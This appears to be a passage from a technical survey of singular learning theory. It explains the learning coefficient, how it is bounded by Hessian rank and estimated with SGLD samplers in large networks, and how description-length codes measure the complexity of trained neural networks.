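By volume, one effective parameter is a better count than zero. At the tolerance of 0.00005 used earlier, the low-loss region fills 5.6 percent of the square [−1, 1]². For the one-weight model f(x) = wx, it fills 1 percent of the interval [−1, 1]. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold shrinks these shares to 0.79 and 0.1 percent, a factor of 7 for the region around the origin and 10 for the one-weight model. The logarithm accounts for the difference. For the region around the origin, an exponent fitted to the two tolerances is about 0.43, and it approaches ½ slowly as the tolerance tightens.

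Elsewhere on the axes, for example near w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, the loss is approximately 4.5w₂², so the Hessian has rank 1, λ is ½ and m is 1. Along either axis, the Hessian rank drops from 1 to 0 at the origin and then returns to 1. The extra freedom at the origin affects m but not λ, which stays at ½ throughout.

The coefficient also avoids the scaling problem of MacKay's soft count. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves λ unchanged. In the network with true product 1, λ is therefore ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and the difference in curvature between these points affects only the constant c.

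### Free energy and the choice between solutions

Watanabe's main theorem connects λ to Bayesian model comparison. Let φ(w) be a prior, a probability density over parameters chosen before seeing data. The free energy of n observations is

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(x₁|w)···p(xₙ|w) φ(w) dw.

The integral is the probability that the model gives the data, averaged over the prior, so a low free energy means the model predicted the data well. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, at some parameter w₀, then

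Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a term that stays bounded.

Lₙ(w₀) is the average log loss at w₀. The other two terms come from the volume law. A parameter whose expected loss is K above the minimum makes the data less probable by a factor of roughly e^(−nK), so parameters with K much larger than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral. The integral is therefore about the probability of the data at w₀ times V(1/n), and −log V(1/n) is λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n plus a constant.

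In a regular model λ is d/2, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard penalty for the number of parameters. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, compared BIC with the formula using the correct λ on a three-by-three table for 132 patients with schizophrenia, showing how often relatives visited and how long recovery took. The model had nine parameters and assumed two hidden groups of patients. The exact log of the integral was −273.2. BIC, which uses a coefficient of 9/2, gave −280.8, and the correct coefficient of 7/2 gave −275.9. The nine parameters can produce only a seven-dimensional family of tables, which agrees with 2λ = 7.

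Levine states that averaging the predictions of all parameters, weighted by the posterior (the prior updated on the data), gives an expected log loss about λ/n above the minimum, where λ is the same learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. With λ = 500 and 100,000 examples, the excess is 0.005 per example.

The formula also applies near a single minimum, with that minimum's own λ. If two solutions have the same loss but coefficients of 40 and 42, then at n = 10,000 the posterior probability near the first is larger by a factor of order n², or 100 million, before constants. If the losses differ, the solution with the lower free energy can change with n. A solution whose loss is higher by 0.01 but whose λ is lower by 5 has the lower free energy up to about 4,200 examples, where n/log n reaches 500. Beyond that, the solution with the lower loss also has the lower free energy.

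This theorem is about Bayesian posteriors, but networks are trained by gradient descent. Levine says a central open question is whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. For now, a low λ explains why a Bayesian would prefer a solution, but not why training found it.

### Local and global coefficients

The global learning coefficient depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior. It equals the smallest local coefficient among all the best parameters. The local coefficient of a particular trained network can be larger.

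*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) shows how the learning coefficient and curvature differ in a network with one hidden neuron whose activation is a power. With squaring, the network is f(x) = w₂·(w₁x)². If the target is zero, setting either weight to zero fits it exactly. Where w₂ = 0 and w₁ is not zero, the loss grows like w₂², so the local coefficient is ½. Where w₁ = 0 and w₂ is not zero, the loss grows like w₁⁴, so the local coefficient is ¼. The global coefficient is the smaller of the two, ¼. Both cases give the same function, but with 10,000 examples the posterior favours w₁ = 0 over w₂ = 0 by a factor of order 10.

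So λ depends on the parameter setting and the loss around it, and two networks that compute the same function can have different values of λ. The definition also requires a minimum, because at a saddle point some nearby parameters have a lower loss, and their volume does not shrink to zero with ε.

### Bounds from the Hessian rank

The Hessian still limits what λ can be. If it has rank r at a minimum with d parameters, then

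r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

A change of variables can turn the excess loss near the minimum into u₁² + ... + u_r² plus a function g of the other d − r variables. The squares contribute r/2 to λ and g contributes at least zero, which gives the lower bound λ ≥ r/2.

For the upper bound, g must start at fourth order or later. It has no quadratic terms, because those would add to the rank, and no cubic terms, because a cubic would be negative on one side of the minimum. So if the first r variables range up to √ε and the others up to ε^(1/4), the excess loss is at most a constant times ε throughout this box. The box has volume proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d−r)/4), so V(ε) is at least a constant times that. Each direction without curvature therefore counts as at most half a parameter.

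Lin proved the upper bound for losses that are sums of squares. Graziani tightened it for polynomial networks by not counting directions of exact symmetry in d, since they contribute nothing.

When r is far below d, the bounds are too loose to be useful. With a million parameters and a rank of 1,000, λ could be anywhere from 500 to 250,250. With a rank of 900,000, λ must lie between 450,000 and 475,000, but a network like that has little degeneracy to measure.

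Near-zero eigenvalues also complicate the learning coefficient. The loss u² + 10⁻⁸v² has a Hessian of rank 2 and λ = 1, the same as u² + v². But if v stays between −1 and 1, the second term never exceeds 10⁻⁸, and at any larger tolerance the volume behaves as if v were free. If a trained network's Hessian has full rank but mostly tiny eigenvalues, as Saghir and colleagues expect, the strict value of λ is d/2. A small effective number of parameters would then have to come from how the volume shrinks at a realistic tolerance, not from the limit that defines λ.

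### Where λ falls between the bounds

Exact results for particular models show that λ can lie near either end of the range. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, study the part of an attention head that decides where the head looks. Its two matrices, the query and key matrices A and B, affect the result only through the product ABᵀ. They keep the rest of the network fixed and assume that the true product has rank s, and that any change to the product changes the attention probabilities. For an input of width p and a head of width k ≤ p, at the point where the unused columns of both matrices are zero,

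λ = s(2p − s)/2 + ½[(p − s)(k − s) − ⌊(k − s)²/4⌋],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first term is half the Hessian rank, and the second is what curvature misses. With p = k = 1, this gives ½ for the two-weight network whether the target is zero or not. The values below are for p = 512 and k = 64, a head with 65,536 parameters.

| Rank of the true product | Hessian rank r | Lower bound r/2 | λ | Upper bound |
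|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 61,440 | 30,720 | 30,720 | 31,744 |
| 32 | 31,744 | 15,872 | 23,424 | 24,320 |
| 8 | 8,128 | 4,064 | 17,784 | 18,416 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15,872 | 16,384 |

When the true product has full rank, the only flat directions are the 4,096 exact symmetries, and λ equals its lower bound. When the true product is zero, the Hessian is zero too, but 2λ is 31,744, almost half of all the parameters.

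Varadarajan and colleagues do not calculate λ for other weights with the same product, but it is easy to find when the true product is zero, B is zero and the columns of A are linearly independent. Near such a point, the loss grows like the sum of the squared entries of B, so the Hessian rank is 32,768 and λ is 16,384. The Hessian rank differs by 32,768 between this point and the one where both matrices are zero, but λ differs by only 512.

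A layer of tanh neurons gives the opposite result. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and presents them as a shopping problem. The simplest case has one input, one output, no biases, a target of zero, and all weights at zero. The prices are the powers of x in the activation's Taylor series, with one item for sale at each price. The budget is the number of hidden neurons, and the bound on 2λ is the number of items that budget can buy.

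For tanh, successive items count 1, 3, 5 and so on toward a limit, which is 100 for a layer of 100 neurons. Exactly ten items fit, because 1 + 3 + ... + 19 = 100. The network has 200 weights and a Hessian of rank 0. From the rank alone, 2λ could be as high as 100, but it is at most 10. With a single input, Kurumadani's bound agrees with exact values from earlier work.

The reason is visible in the output, which for input weights bᵢ and output weights aᵢ is

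Σ aᵢ·tanh(bᵢx) = x·Σ aᵢbᵢ − (x³/3)·Σ aᵢbᵢ³ + ...

Each later term contains a higher power of the input weights. When these weights are small, the later terms are negligible regardless of the output weights, so only the first few sums constrain anything. By this count, a layer of 10,000 neurons would have at most 100 effective parameters.

In both examples the Hessian is zero when all the weights are zero, yet 2λ is 48 percent of the parameter count for the attention head and at most 5 percent for the tanh layer. No formula that uses only d and r could give both results.

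### Which models have exact values

Mathematicians have found exact learning coefficients for a limited set of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) lists mixture models, factor analysis, some Bayesian networks and deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearity. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) adds ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

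Polynomial networks, whose activation raises its input to a fixed power q, are the main nonlinear case with results for many layers. Graziani proves that if the Hessian rank is as large as the network's symmetries allow at every weight setting that fits the target, then λ is half that rank, so curvature alone determines it. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for large enough q, the rank falls below this maximum exactly at settings where some neuron can be removed, because its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero or its incoming weights are proportional to another neuron's.

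Together, these results give λ = (d − H)/2 for a typical target that needs all H hidden neurons. This lowers the effective parameter count by only one per hidden neuron, the same reduction that rescaling gives in ReLU networks. In these networks, a coefficient far below d/2 therefore requires a target that a smaller network could also compute.

However, the proof requires a very large power q for deep networks, such as q > 72,900 for three layers of weights with at most ten neurons per layer. For one hidden layer, q = 3 is enough if the layers do not widen from input to output.

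Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues have an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial loss, but only in two variables. They applied it to networks with squaring activations in which every layer reuses the same small weight matrix, built from two parameters. When both parameters are zero, the network outputs zero, and λ is 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124 for one to five layers. The effective number of parameters therefore falls from 1.5 with one layer to about 0.05 with five.

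This is a clear but extreme case of depth lowering the count. The researchers note that the likely cause is the repeated weights, which make the loss flatter around zero with each added layer. The computing time also grows quickly. With cubing in place of squaring, the calculation for the five-layer network did not finish within an hour, even though the network still has only two parameters.

These results are hard to apply to the networks in use, because they assume that the model can represent the truth exactly, and most also require knowing the target function. Kurumadani writes that even for one hidden layer with smooth activations, broadly applicable formulas remain largely unknown. For a deep nonlinear network trained on real data, the only general method is to estimate λ by sampling parameters near the trained ones.

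## How well can the learning coefficient be estimated in large networks?

To estimate λ at trained parameters w*, Lau and colleagues draw many parameter settings near w* and measure how far their average training loss lies above the loss at w*:

λ̂ = nβ·(average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)).

Here n is the number of training examples and β is an inverse temperature. The draws follow a probability density proportional to

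exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours settings with low loss, and the second keeps them close to w*.

The volume law explains why this gives λ. We write τ for nβ and ignore the second term. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε is cε^λ, the excess loss of a random draw has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)·e^(−τε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/τ, so multiplying the average excess loss by τ gives λ. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, τ is about 72,000, so a network with λ = 1,000 would have an average excess loss of about 0.014.

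Exact draws are out of reach for a large network, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step is

w ← w − (η/2)·(τ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)) + √η·(Gaussian noise),

where η is the step size and the gradient comes from a random batch of examples. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

### The estimate for a quadratic loss

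Suppose the excess loss is exactly ½Σμᵢuᵢ², where the μᵢ are the curvatures of the average loss. The draws are then Gaussian, with variance 1/(τμᵢ + γ) in direction i, so that direction adds ½μᵢ/(τμᵢ + γ) to the average excess loss. Multiplying by τ and writing r² for 1/γ gives

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ/(1 + τr²μᵢ).

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that this is half of MacKay's well-determined parameter count. The penalty γ corresponds to MacKay's α, and τ replaces the number of examples, so β = 1/log n gives the count for a data set of n/log n examples.

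If the curvature μᵢ is far below 1/(τr²) in every direction, the estimate is ½τr² times the trace of the Hessian, so it depends on how sharply the loss curves rather than on how many directions are constrained. If every nonzero curvature is far above 1/(τr²), the estimate is half the rank of the Hessian.

### The settings and how they fail

The inverse temperature β controls how high a loss the draws reach. If β is too small, they reach settings with clearly worse loss, where the volume law may not hold. If it is too large, the loss differences are so small that the peculiarities of the training sample matter. Lau and colleagues take β = 1/log n from a theorem by Watanabe that covers draws confined to a bounded neighbourhood. The Gaussian penalty sets no strict boundary, so they only conjecture that the estimate still approaches λ.

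The estimate can approach the learning coefficient λ very slowly as τ increases. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates the estimate's exact average for the loss u²v², where λ is ½. With τ = 10,000 and r = 2, perfect sampling gives 0.43. The shortfall is roughly 1/(log(16τr⁴) − 0.58), so halving it would require a τ about 1.4 million times larger.

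If the localization strength γ is too small, the chain of draws can move into a region of lower loss and make the estimate negative. If γ is too large, the penalty outweighs the gradient and the draws no longer reflect the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10.

The steepest direction limits the step size. For a quadratic direction and a weak penalty, finite steps multiply the direction's contribution by 1/(1 − ητμ/4), which makes it 5 percent too high when ητμ is 0.2. The chain diverges when ητμ reaches 4. To detect such errors, Lau and colleagues compute the acceptance probability that an exact sampler would assign to each step, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. In their appendix, they advise a larger step when the average is below this range, which must be a mistake, because larger steps cause more numerical error.

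Too few steps make the estimate too low. The chain starts at w*, and if the penalty is weak, its variance in a direction with curvature μ reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−ητμT) of its final value after T steps. Because η must stay below 4/(τμ) for the steepest direction, a direction with a millionth of that curvature needs at least 250,000 steps to reach 63 percent of its final variance. Lau and colleagues run the chain until the loss stops rising, and in their experiments they use only the last tenth of the draws.

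Their ResNet18 experiments on CIFAR-10 used η = 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and up to 3,000 steps. In a direction without curvature, the noise would move the parameters by only about 0.024 over 3,000 steps, although γ would allow a distance of 1. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a direction would need a curvature of about 0.25 to reach half its full contribution by the end of the run, whereas 0.0002 would be enough for a fully converged sampler. So by this quadratic calculation, the length of the run set the size of the neighbourhood, and γ had almost no effect.

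### When an estimate says more than curvature

The quadratic formula gives a plausible positive number for any network with some curvature, so such a number is not evidence of higher-order structure by itself. Ji and colleagues measured how much higher-order terms add to the estimate in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, when it closes nested brackets. They changed one attention head or one MLP (a block of ordinary neurons) at a time, and kept the changes small enough that the predictions stayed nearly the same. Standard SGLD does not stay within that range. They used the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions as the loss, which makes the trained weights an exact minimum. At τr² = 10,000, the higher-order terms changed the estimate by a median of 0.03 percent across 33 components, and by less than 0.33 percent in nine cases out of ten.

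The quadratic estimate also did not level off as τr² increased. Between 10⁴ and 10⁶, each tenfold increase in τr² multiplied the estimate by about four, because the curvatures lack the gap required for a stable MacKay count.

In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) compared SGLD estimates of the learning coefficient with half of MacKay's count, computed from an approximate Fisher matrix. The comparison covered separate blocks of small networks trained with seven optimizers. The rank correlation was 0.82 for MLP blocks and 0.79 for attention blocks, so curvature alone recovered most of the SGLD ordering.

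An estimate would reflect more than curvature if it differed from the quadratic formula by more than the sampling error while the draws still preserved the network's behaviour. Ji and colleagues' method tests this directly by evaluating the true loss and its quadratic approximation on the same draws. It would also be good evidence if the estimate stayed constant as τ grew a hundredfold, at a value well above half the number of curved directions, because directions without curvature would then have to be contributing. Researchers can check the sampler against the exact λ in cases where it is known and differs from half the Hessian rank.

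### Tests against known answers

We can check estimates against exact values in deep linear networks, because Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the global learning coefficient of these networks in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated 545 random networks with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. The estimates followed the exact values over the whole range, both at randomly generated solutions and at solutions found by training. The researchers had to retune the sampler for each network size, and some chains diverged.

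Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that this test is flawed because the global coefficient is only a lower bound for the local coefficient at a random solution. The resulting error may be small, since the local coefficients of the two solutions compared earlier for an attention head with zero product differed by only 3 percent, but the test cannot separate this error from sampler error.

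The benchmark uses solutions whose local learning coefficient, λ, is known exactly. "Special" solutions are the most degenerate, and Aoyagi's formula gives their λ. "Generic" solutions are usually less degenerate, and finding their λ requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limits these tests to networks with about 10,000 parameters. Tests on special solutions go up to 100 million parameters. All layers in a network have the same width, and each sampler takes 50,000 steps with a million training examples.

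The special solutions test whether an estimator captures more than curvature. For ten layers of width 1,000 whose product has rank 250, half the Hessian rank at a special solution is 218,750, but Aoyagi's formula gives λ ≈ 373,438. An estimate based only on the curvature at that point would be 41 percent too low.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared SGLD with four variants. The RMSProp variant divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, and an Adam-like variant adds a correction from running averages of past gradients. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, give the parameters momentum. Every sampler had an average relative error of zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam-like variants were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had less scatter for a given average error. This advantage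 was clear at 1 and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and doubtful at 100,000.

The researchers also counted how often a sampler put a pair of networks in the right order. The same two variants did best for the larger networks, and they ordered networks well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values.

The errors also depended on the kind of solution in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, with step sizes tuned for accuracy.

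| Sampler | Special solutions | Generic solutions |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | too low, more scatter | accurate |
| RMSProp variant | slightly too high, more scatter | consistently too high |
| Adam-like variant | slightly too high, more scatter | consistently too high |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | similar accuracy, more scatter | accurate |

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. SGLD's low values at special solutions would be expected if the chain had not travelled far enough along the directions without curvature, but Hitchcock and Hoogland found that larger steps mostly caused numerical failures.

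When the true learning coefficient is unknown, it matters whether a sampler's failures are easy to detect. If the step size is too large, the RMSProp variant gives estimates far above the maximum of d/2, or no number. The Adam-like variant gets worse gradually, with no clear sign of failure. In a four-layer language model, plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but wrong estimates for individual attention heads, while the RMSProp variant gave consistent curves over training.

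No theorem yet explains why these samplers work. The usual convergence proofs for SGLD require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly, but the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N. Hitchcock and Hoogland see which region the chains effectively explore as a central question.

Success on linear networks may not carry over to nonlinear ones. In a deep linear network, λ is always half the codimension of the set of solutions, which is the dimension of the parameter space minus the dimension of that set. In other networks λ can be much smaller than half the codimension, and the benchmark includes no such case. For example, in the layer of 100 tanh neurons discussed earlier, with all weights at zero, half the codimension is 50 but λ is at most 5.

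### Noise and unfinished training

The estimator assumes that w* is a minimum, which is not true partway through training. If the loss has gradient g at w* and no curvature, the draws centre on w* − τr²g and the estimate is −τ²r²‖g‖², which can be very negative when the gradient is steep.

Cai builds on a method that Toru Imai proposed in 2019, which uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/τ², so multiplying the variance by τ² also gives λ, without a baseline loss. But the loss at each draw usually comes from a small batch, and batch noise adds to the variance. Cai therefore evaluates every draw on several batches, estimates the noise from the spread of the resulting losses, and subtracts it. On the toy loss u² with artificial noise, the raw variance gave an estimate of 6.83 and the corrected variance gave 0.58. The exact value for that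 step size is 0.55, and λ is ½.

Cai then followed five small networks trained on MNIST. The averages were:

| Epoch | Rise in mean loss, times τ | Raw variance, times τ² | Corrected variance, times τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5 percent of the raw variance. The raw variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100, but after batch noise was removed, the variance rose in all five networks. The rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization strength. It disappeared when Cai removed the part of the loss that varies linearly with the parameters, so it may reflect the slope of the loss and isn't good evidence that λ rose.

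At epoch 100, the estimate from the mean is 373 and the estimate from the corrected variance is 228, so at most one of them can equal λ. Partly constrained directions are one possible cause of the gap. For a quadratic loss, the mean estimate is half the sum of the MacKay fractions, and the variance estimate is half the sum of their squares, so a direction with fraction 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the mean estimate and 0.125 to the variance estimate.

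### Reading one direction at a time

Shirodkar avoids sampling by moving the parameters a distance t along a single degenerate direction and measuring how fast the Fisher information in that direction grows. If the loss rises like t^(2k), the Fisher information rises like t^(2(k−1)), and the learning coefficient for that direction is 1/(2k). For example, a slope of 4 on a log-log plot of Fisher information against t means k = 3 and a coefficient of 1/6.

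The measured orders k matched the theoretical predictions where those exist. Trained linear networks with 3, 4 and 5 layers gave k = 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. In vision transformers trained on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, k was 3.00 for neurons with a squared ReLU and about 2 for neurons with GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. SGLD can't be used to check these values because it gives one number for a whole network or block.

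The method requires choosing which directions to measure, and a random direction almost never has a higher order. The coefficients measured along different directions also don't always add up to λ. They do for the loss u² + v⁴, where they are ½ and ¼, but where sets of solutions cross, as in u²v², λ is the smallest of the coefficients. Shirodkar's rules for combining the coefficients reproduced λ in twelve simple cases but failed for wide deep linear networks. Sampling remains the practical way to estimate the total coefficient of a large network.

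Sampling also failed in some cases in Shirodkar's comparison. SGLD converged to a positive estimate for only 11 of 18 checkpoints of small transformers trained on modular addition. For those 11, the SGLD estimates had a rank correlation of 0.66 with estimates based on counting dead neurons.

### Orderings and absolute counts

Current estimates are most useful for comparing networks of one architecture under identical sampler settings. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18, using five random seeds per training setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum each led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks had reached a training loss near zero. They do not interpret the absolute values, because nobody knows the true λ of these networks. The estimates are useful for ranking the networks, but the lower values do not show that λ itself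 fell, since smaller curvatures would also lower the estimate.

Comparisons over time need more care, because a network's slope, curvature and batch noise all change as it trains. In Cai's networks, changing only the baseline reversed the trend. The estimate rose by 121 from epoch 40 to epoch 100 when the baseline was the checkpoint's own loss, but fell by 26 when the baseline was the lowest loss the chain visited.

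Even with a perfect sampler, the ordering of two networks' estimates can reverse when the settings change. Suppose one network has 100 directions of curvature 1 and another has 10,000 directions of curvature 0.0001. The quadratic formula gives estimates of 45 for the first and 5 for the second at τr² = 10. The estimates are equal at τr² = 100, and at τr² = 10,000 they are 50 and 2,500. An absolute count therefore means little without τ, γ, the step size and the number of steps. An ordering is more convincing if it holds over a wide range of these settings, or if it agrees with a measurement that needs no sampler, such as how coarsely the weights can be rounded before the loss rises.

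## How many bits does it take to describe a trained network?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data.

An outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode because short code words are scarce. If no code word is the beginning of another, a word of ℓ bits uses up a share 2^(−ℓ) of all possible bit strings. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so if some outcomes get short words, others must get long ones. Rounding up to a whole number of bits adds at most one bit to a whole message. Ten equally likely labels take log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, each.

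For a classifier, imagine a sender who has the inputs and the labels and a receiver who has only the inputs. Without a model, the labels of MNIST's 60,000 training images cost 199 kilobits, and those of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images cost 166. A two-part code sends the weights w first and then the labels, with a total length of

L(w) + Σᵢ −log₂ p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ).

L(w) is the number of bits needed to describe the weights, and the sum is the training loss in bits. The network compresses the labels if using it to encode them saves more than L(w) bits.

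### Why stored weights overstate complexity

At 16 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes up 16 million bits, almost a hundred times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels. But the file would be just as large if the network had trained on ten images or none. The weights of an untrained network come from a random number generator, so a short program and a seed are enough to reproduce them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that file size overestimates the bits needed most for large models trained on relatively little data.

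Some of the file's bits are wasted on excess precision. Even in a regular model, a million examples justify only about ten bits per parameter, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss needs none. Other bits are wasted on distinguishing between sets of weights that compute the same function. For a layer of 100 neurons, the order of the neurons alone accounts for log₂(100!), or about 525 bits.

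### Noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), began with a simple code for the weights. The sender rounds every weight to the same fine tolerance and codes it with a Gaussian distribution of mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each weight w then takes a constant plus w²/(2σ²) nats to send, where one nat is log₂ e ≈ 1.44 bits. Minimizing the length of the whole message is therefore the same as training with weight decay.

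*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a modern counterpart, in which the penalty on a function is the smallest weight norm a network needs to compute it. If the penalty's coefficient grows like the logarithm of the best total code length, minimizing loss plus penalty gives an asymptotically optimal two-part code. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

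The weakness of the 1993 code is that every weight gets the same precision. Hinton and van Camp's remedy was to replace each weight by a Gaussian distribution Q, whose width says how much noise the weight can tolerate, and to code it with a fixed Gaussian distribution P that the receiver also knows. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to work by Wallace in 1990. It works as follows:

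1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value from Q, and sends that value using P.
2. The sender transmits the labels, coded with the network that has these precise weights.
3. The receiver decodes the labels, runs the same training algorithm and obtains the same Q.
4. Knowing both Q and the chosen value, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used.

Those bits can be part of another message that the sender wanted to transmit anyway, so we subtract them from the weight's description length. Suppose P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trained weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.001. At a tolerance of 2⁻³⁰, sending the value takes 32.05 bits on average, and we subtract 22.08, which leaves 9.97 bits for the weight. A finer tolerance increases the bits sent and the bits subtracted equally. If Q has the same mean and standard deviation as P,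 the description length is zero.

In general the net cost is the KL divergence D(Q‖P), and the whole message has an expected length of

D(Q‖P) + E_Q[Σᵢ −log₂ p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

Training adjusts the means and the noise levels together to minimize this sum, which is now called a variational code length. With more noise, the weights take fewer bits to describe, but the labels take more.

This count keeps growing as a direction's curvature increases, while MacKay's levels off. If a direction has curvature μ and the distribution P corresponds to a penalty α, the main term in the number of bits needed to state its position precisely is ½log₂(1 + μ/α). Raising μ/α from 99 to 999,999 increases this term from 3.3 to 10 bits, but increases MacKay's fraction only from 0.99 to almost 1.

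The usual variational code gives each weight independent noise, which works poorly for degenerate networks. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x with true product 6, changing either weight alone changes the output, so with a million examples the code uses about 20 bits for the pair, to leading order. A Gaussian tilted along the flat direction would need about 15 bits, because the solutions lie on a curve. Only noise that follows the curve would achieve the 10 bits needed for the product.

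### Codes that never send the weights

A prequential code avoids choosing a precision. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, training program and random seed. The sender transmits the first few labels at 3.32 bits each, and both sides train on them. The sender codes the next batch of labels using the trained network's predictions, both sides train again on everything so far, and so on. The total length is

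L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where pᵢ₋₁ is the network trained on labels sent before label i. By the end the receiver has all the labels and can train the same final network, although nobody has sent a single weight.

Blier and Ollivier (2018) compared these codes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. For the prequential code on MNIST, they retrained the network each time the number of labels doubled, from 8 to 32,768. The two-part code lengths below come from other groups' networks and leave out the bits needed to encode the labels, so they are lower bounds on the length of the message.

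| Code | MNIST, kilobits | CIFAR-10, kilobits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, pruned or quantized network | over 400 | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, training in a random subspace | over 9.28 | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 | 93.3% |
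| Prequential, switching between models | 4.05 | 34.6 | 93.3% |

Blier and Ollivier also report that the variational code takes 22.2 kilobits on MNIST and reaches 66.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The subspace method trains only 290 coordinates for MNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR-10, and the receiver rebuilds the subspace from a seed.

A network with many parameters can therefore still compress data well. An eight-layer convolutional network coded the MNIST labels in 0.07 bits each, including the bits needed to learn the network. The variational code was surprisingly long, about six times as long on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10, even though its training directly minimizes its length. Blier and Ollivier suggest three possible causes: poor optimization, a Gaussian that fits the true posterior badly, or a weakness of Bayesian coding itself. Changing the prior made little difference. The two-weight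 example shows that independent noise alone can double the number of bits needed to describe the weights.

The prequential figures are upper bounds too. A large network trained on a handful of images can make confident mistakes, which take many bits to correct. On CIFAR-10, the best network's predictions beat uniform guessing after 1,000 labels, but its total message became shorter than the uniform code only after 5,000. Switching to whichever model predicts best at each stage removed 10.7 kilobits, almost a quarter of the message.

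The model's share of the bits is the total minus the bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the final network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this share as the area under the learning curve and above its final level. By this measure, a network is simple if it learns quickly.

The subtraction is a heuristic, because the message contains no separate part for the model. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, called requential coding, in which a "student" network trains on examples generated by a "teacher" network. Any examples drawn from the teacher will work, so the sender needs only enough bits to cover the difference between the two networks' predictions, which is the KL divergence summed over training. The result is an explicit code for the student. The prequential estimate is usually larger, but the two methods often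 rank datasets similarly.

### A two-part code based on volume

For regular models, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all have the same leading cost, (d/2)·log₂ n bits more than a code that uses the true distribution. Urdshals and colleagues proved a version for models that are not regular. A two-part code exists whose excess length is

Rₙ = λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a term that stays bounded,

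where λ is the model's global learning coefficient for the true distribution and m is its multiplicity.

The proof replaces the weights with a finite list of distributions that the sender and receiver agree on, chosen so that every distribution the model can express lies within a KL divergence ε of some entry. They give each entry a probability roughly equal to the share of parameter space whose distributions lie within ε of it. If that volume is V(ε) and the whole parameter space has volume 1, the entry's code length is about −log V(ε). A solution that fills more of the parameter space therefore gets a shorter code. Equivalent weight settings add to the volume of the same entry, so the sender uses no bits to distinguish them.

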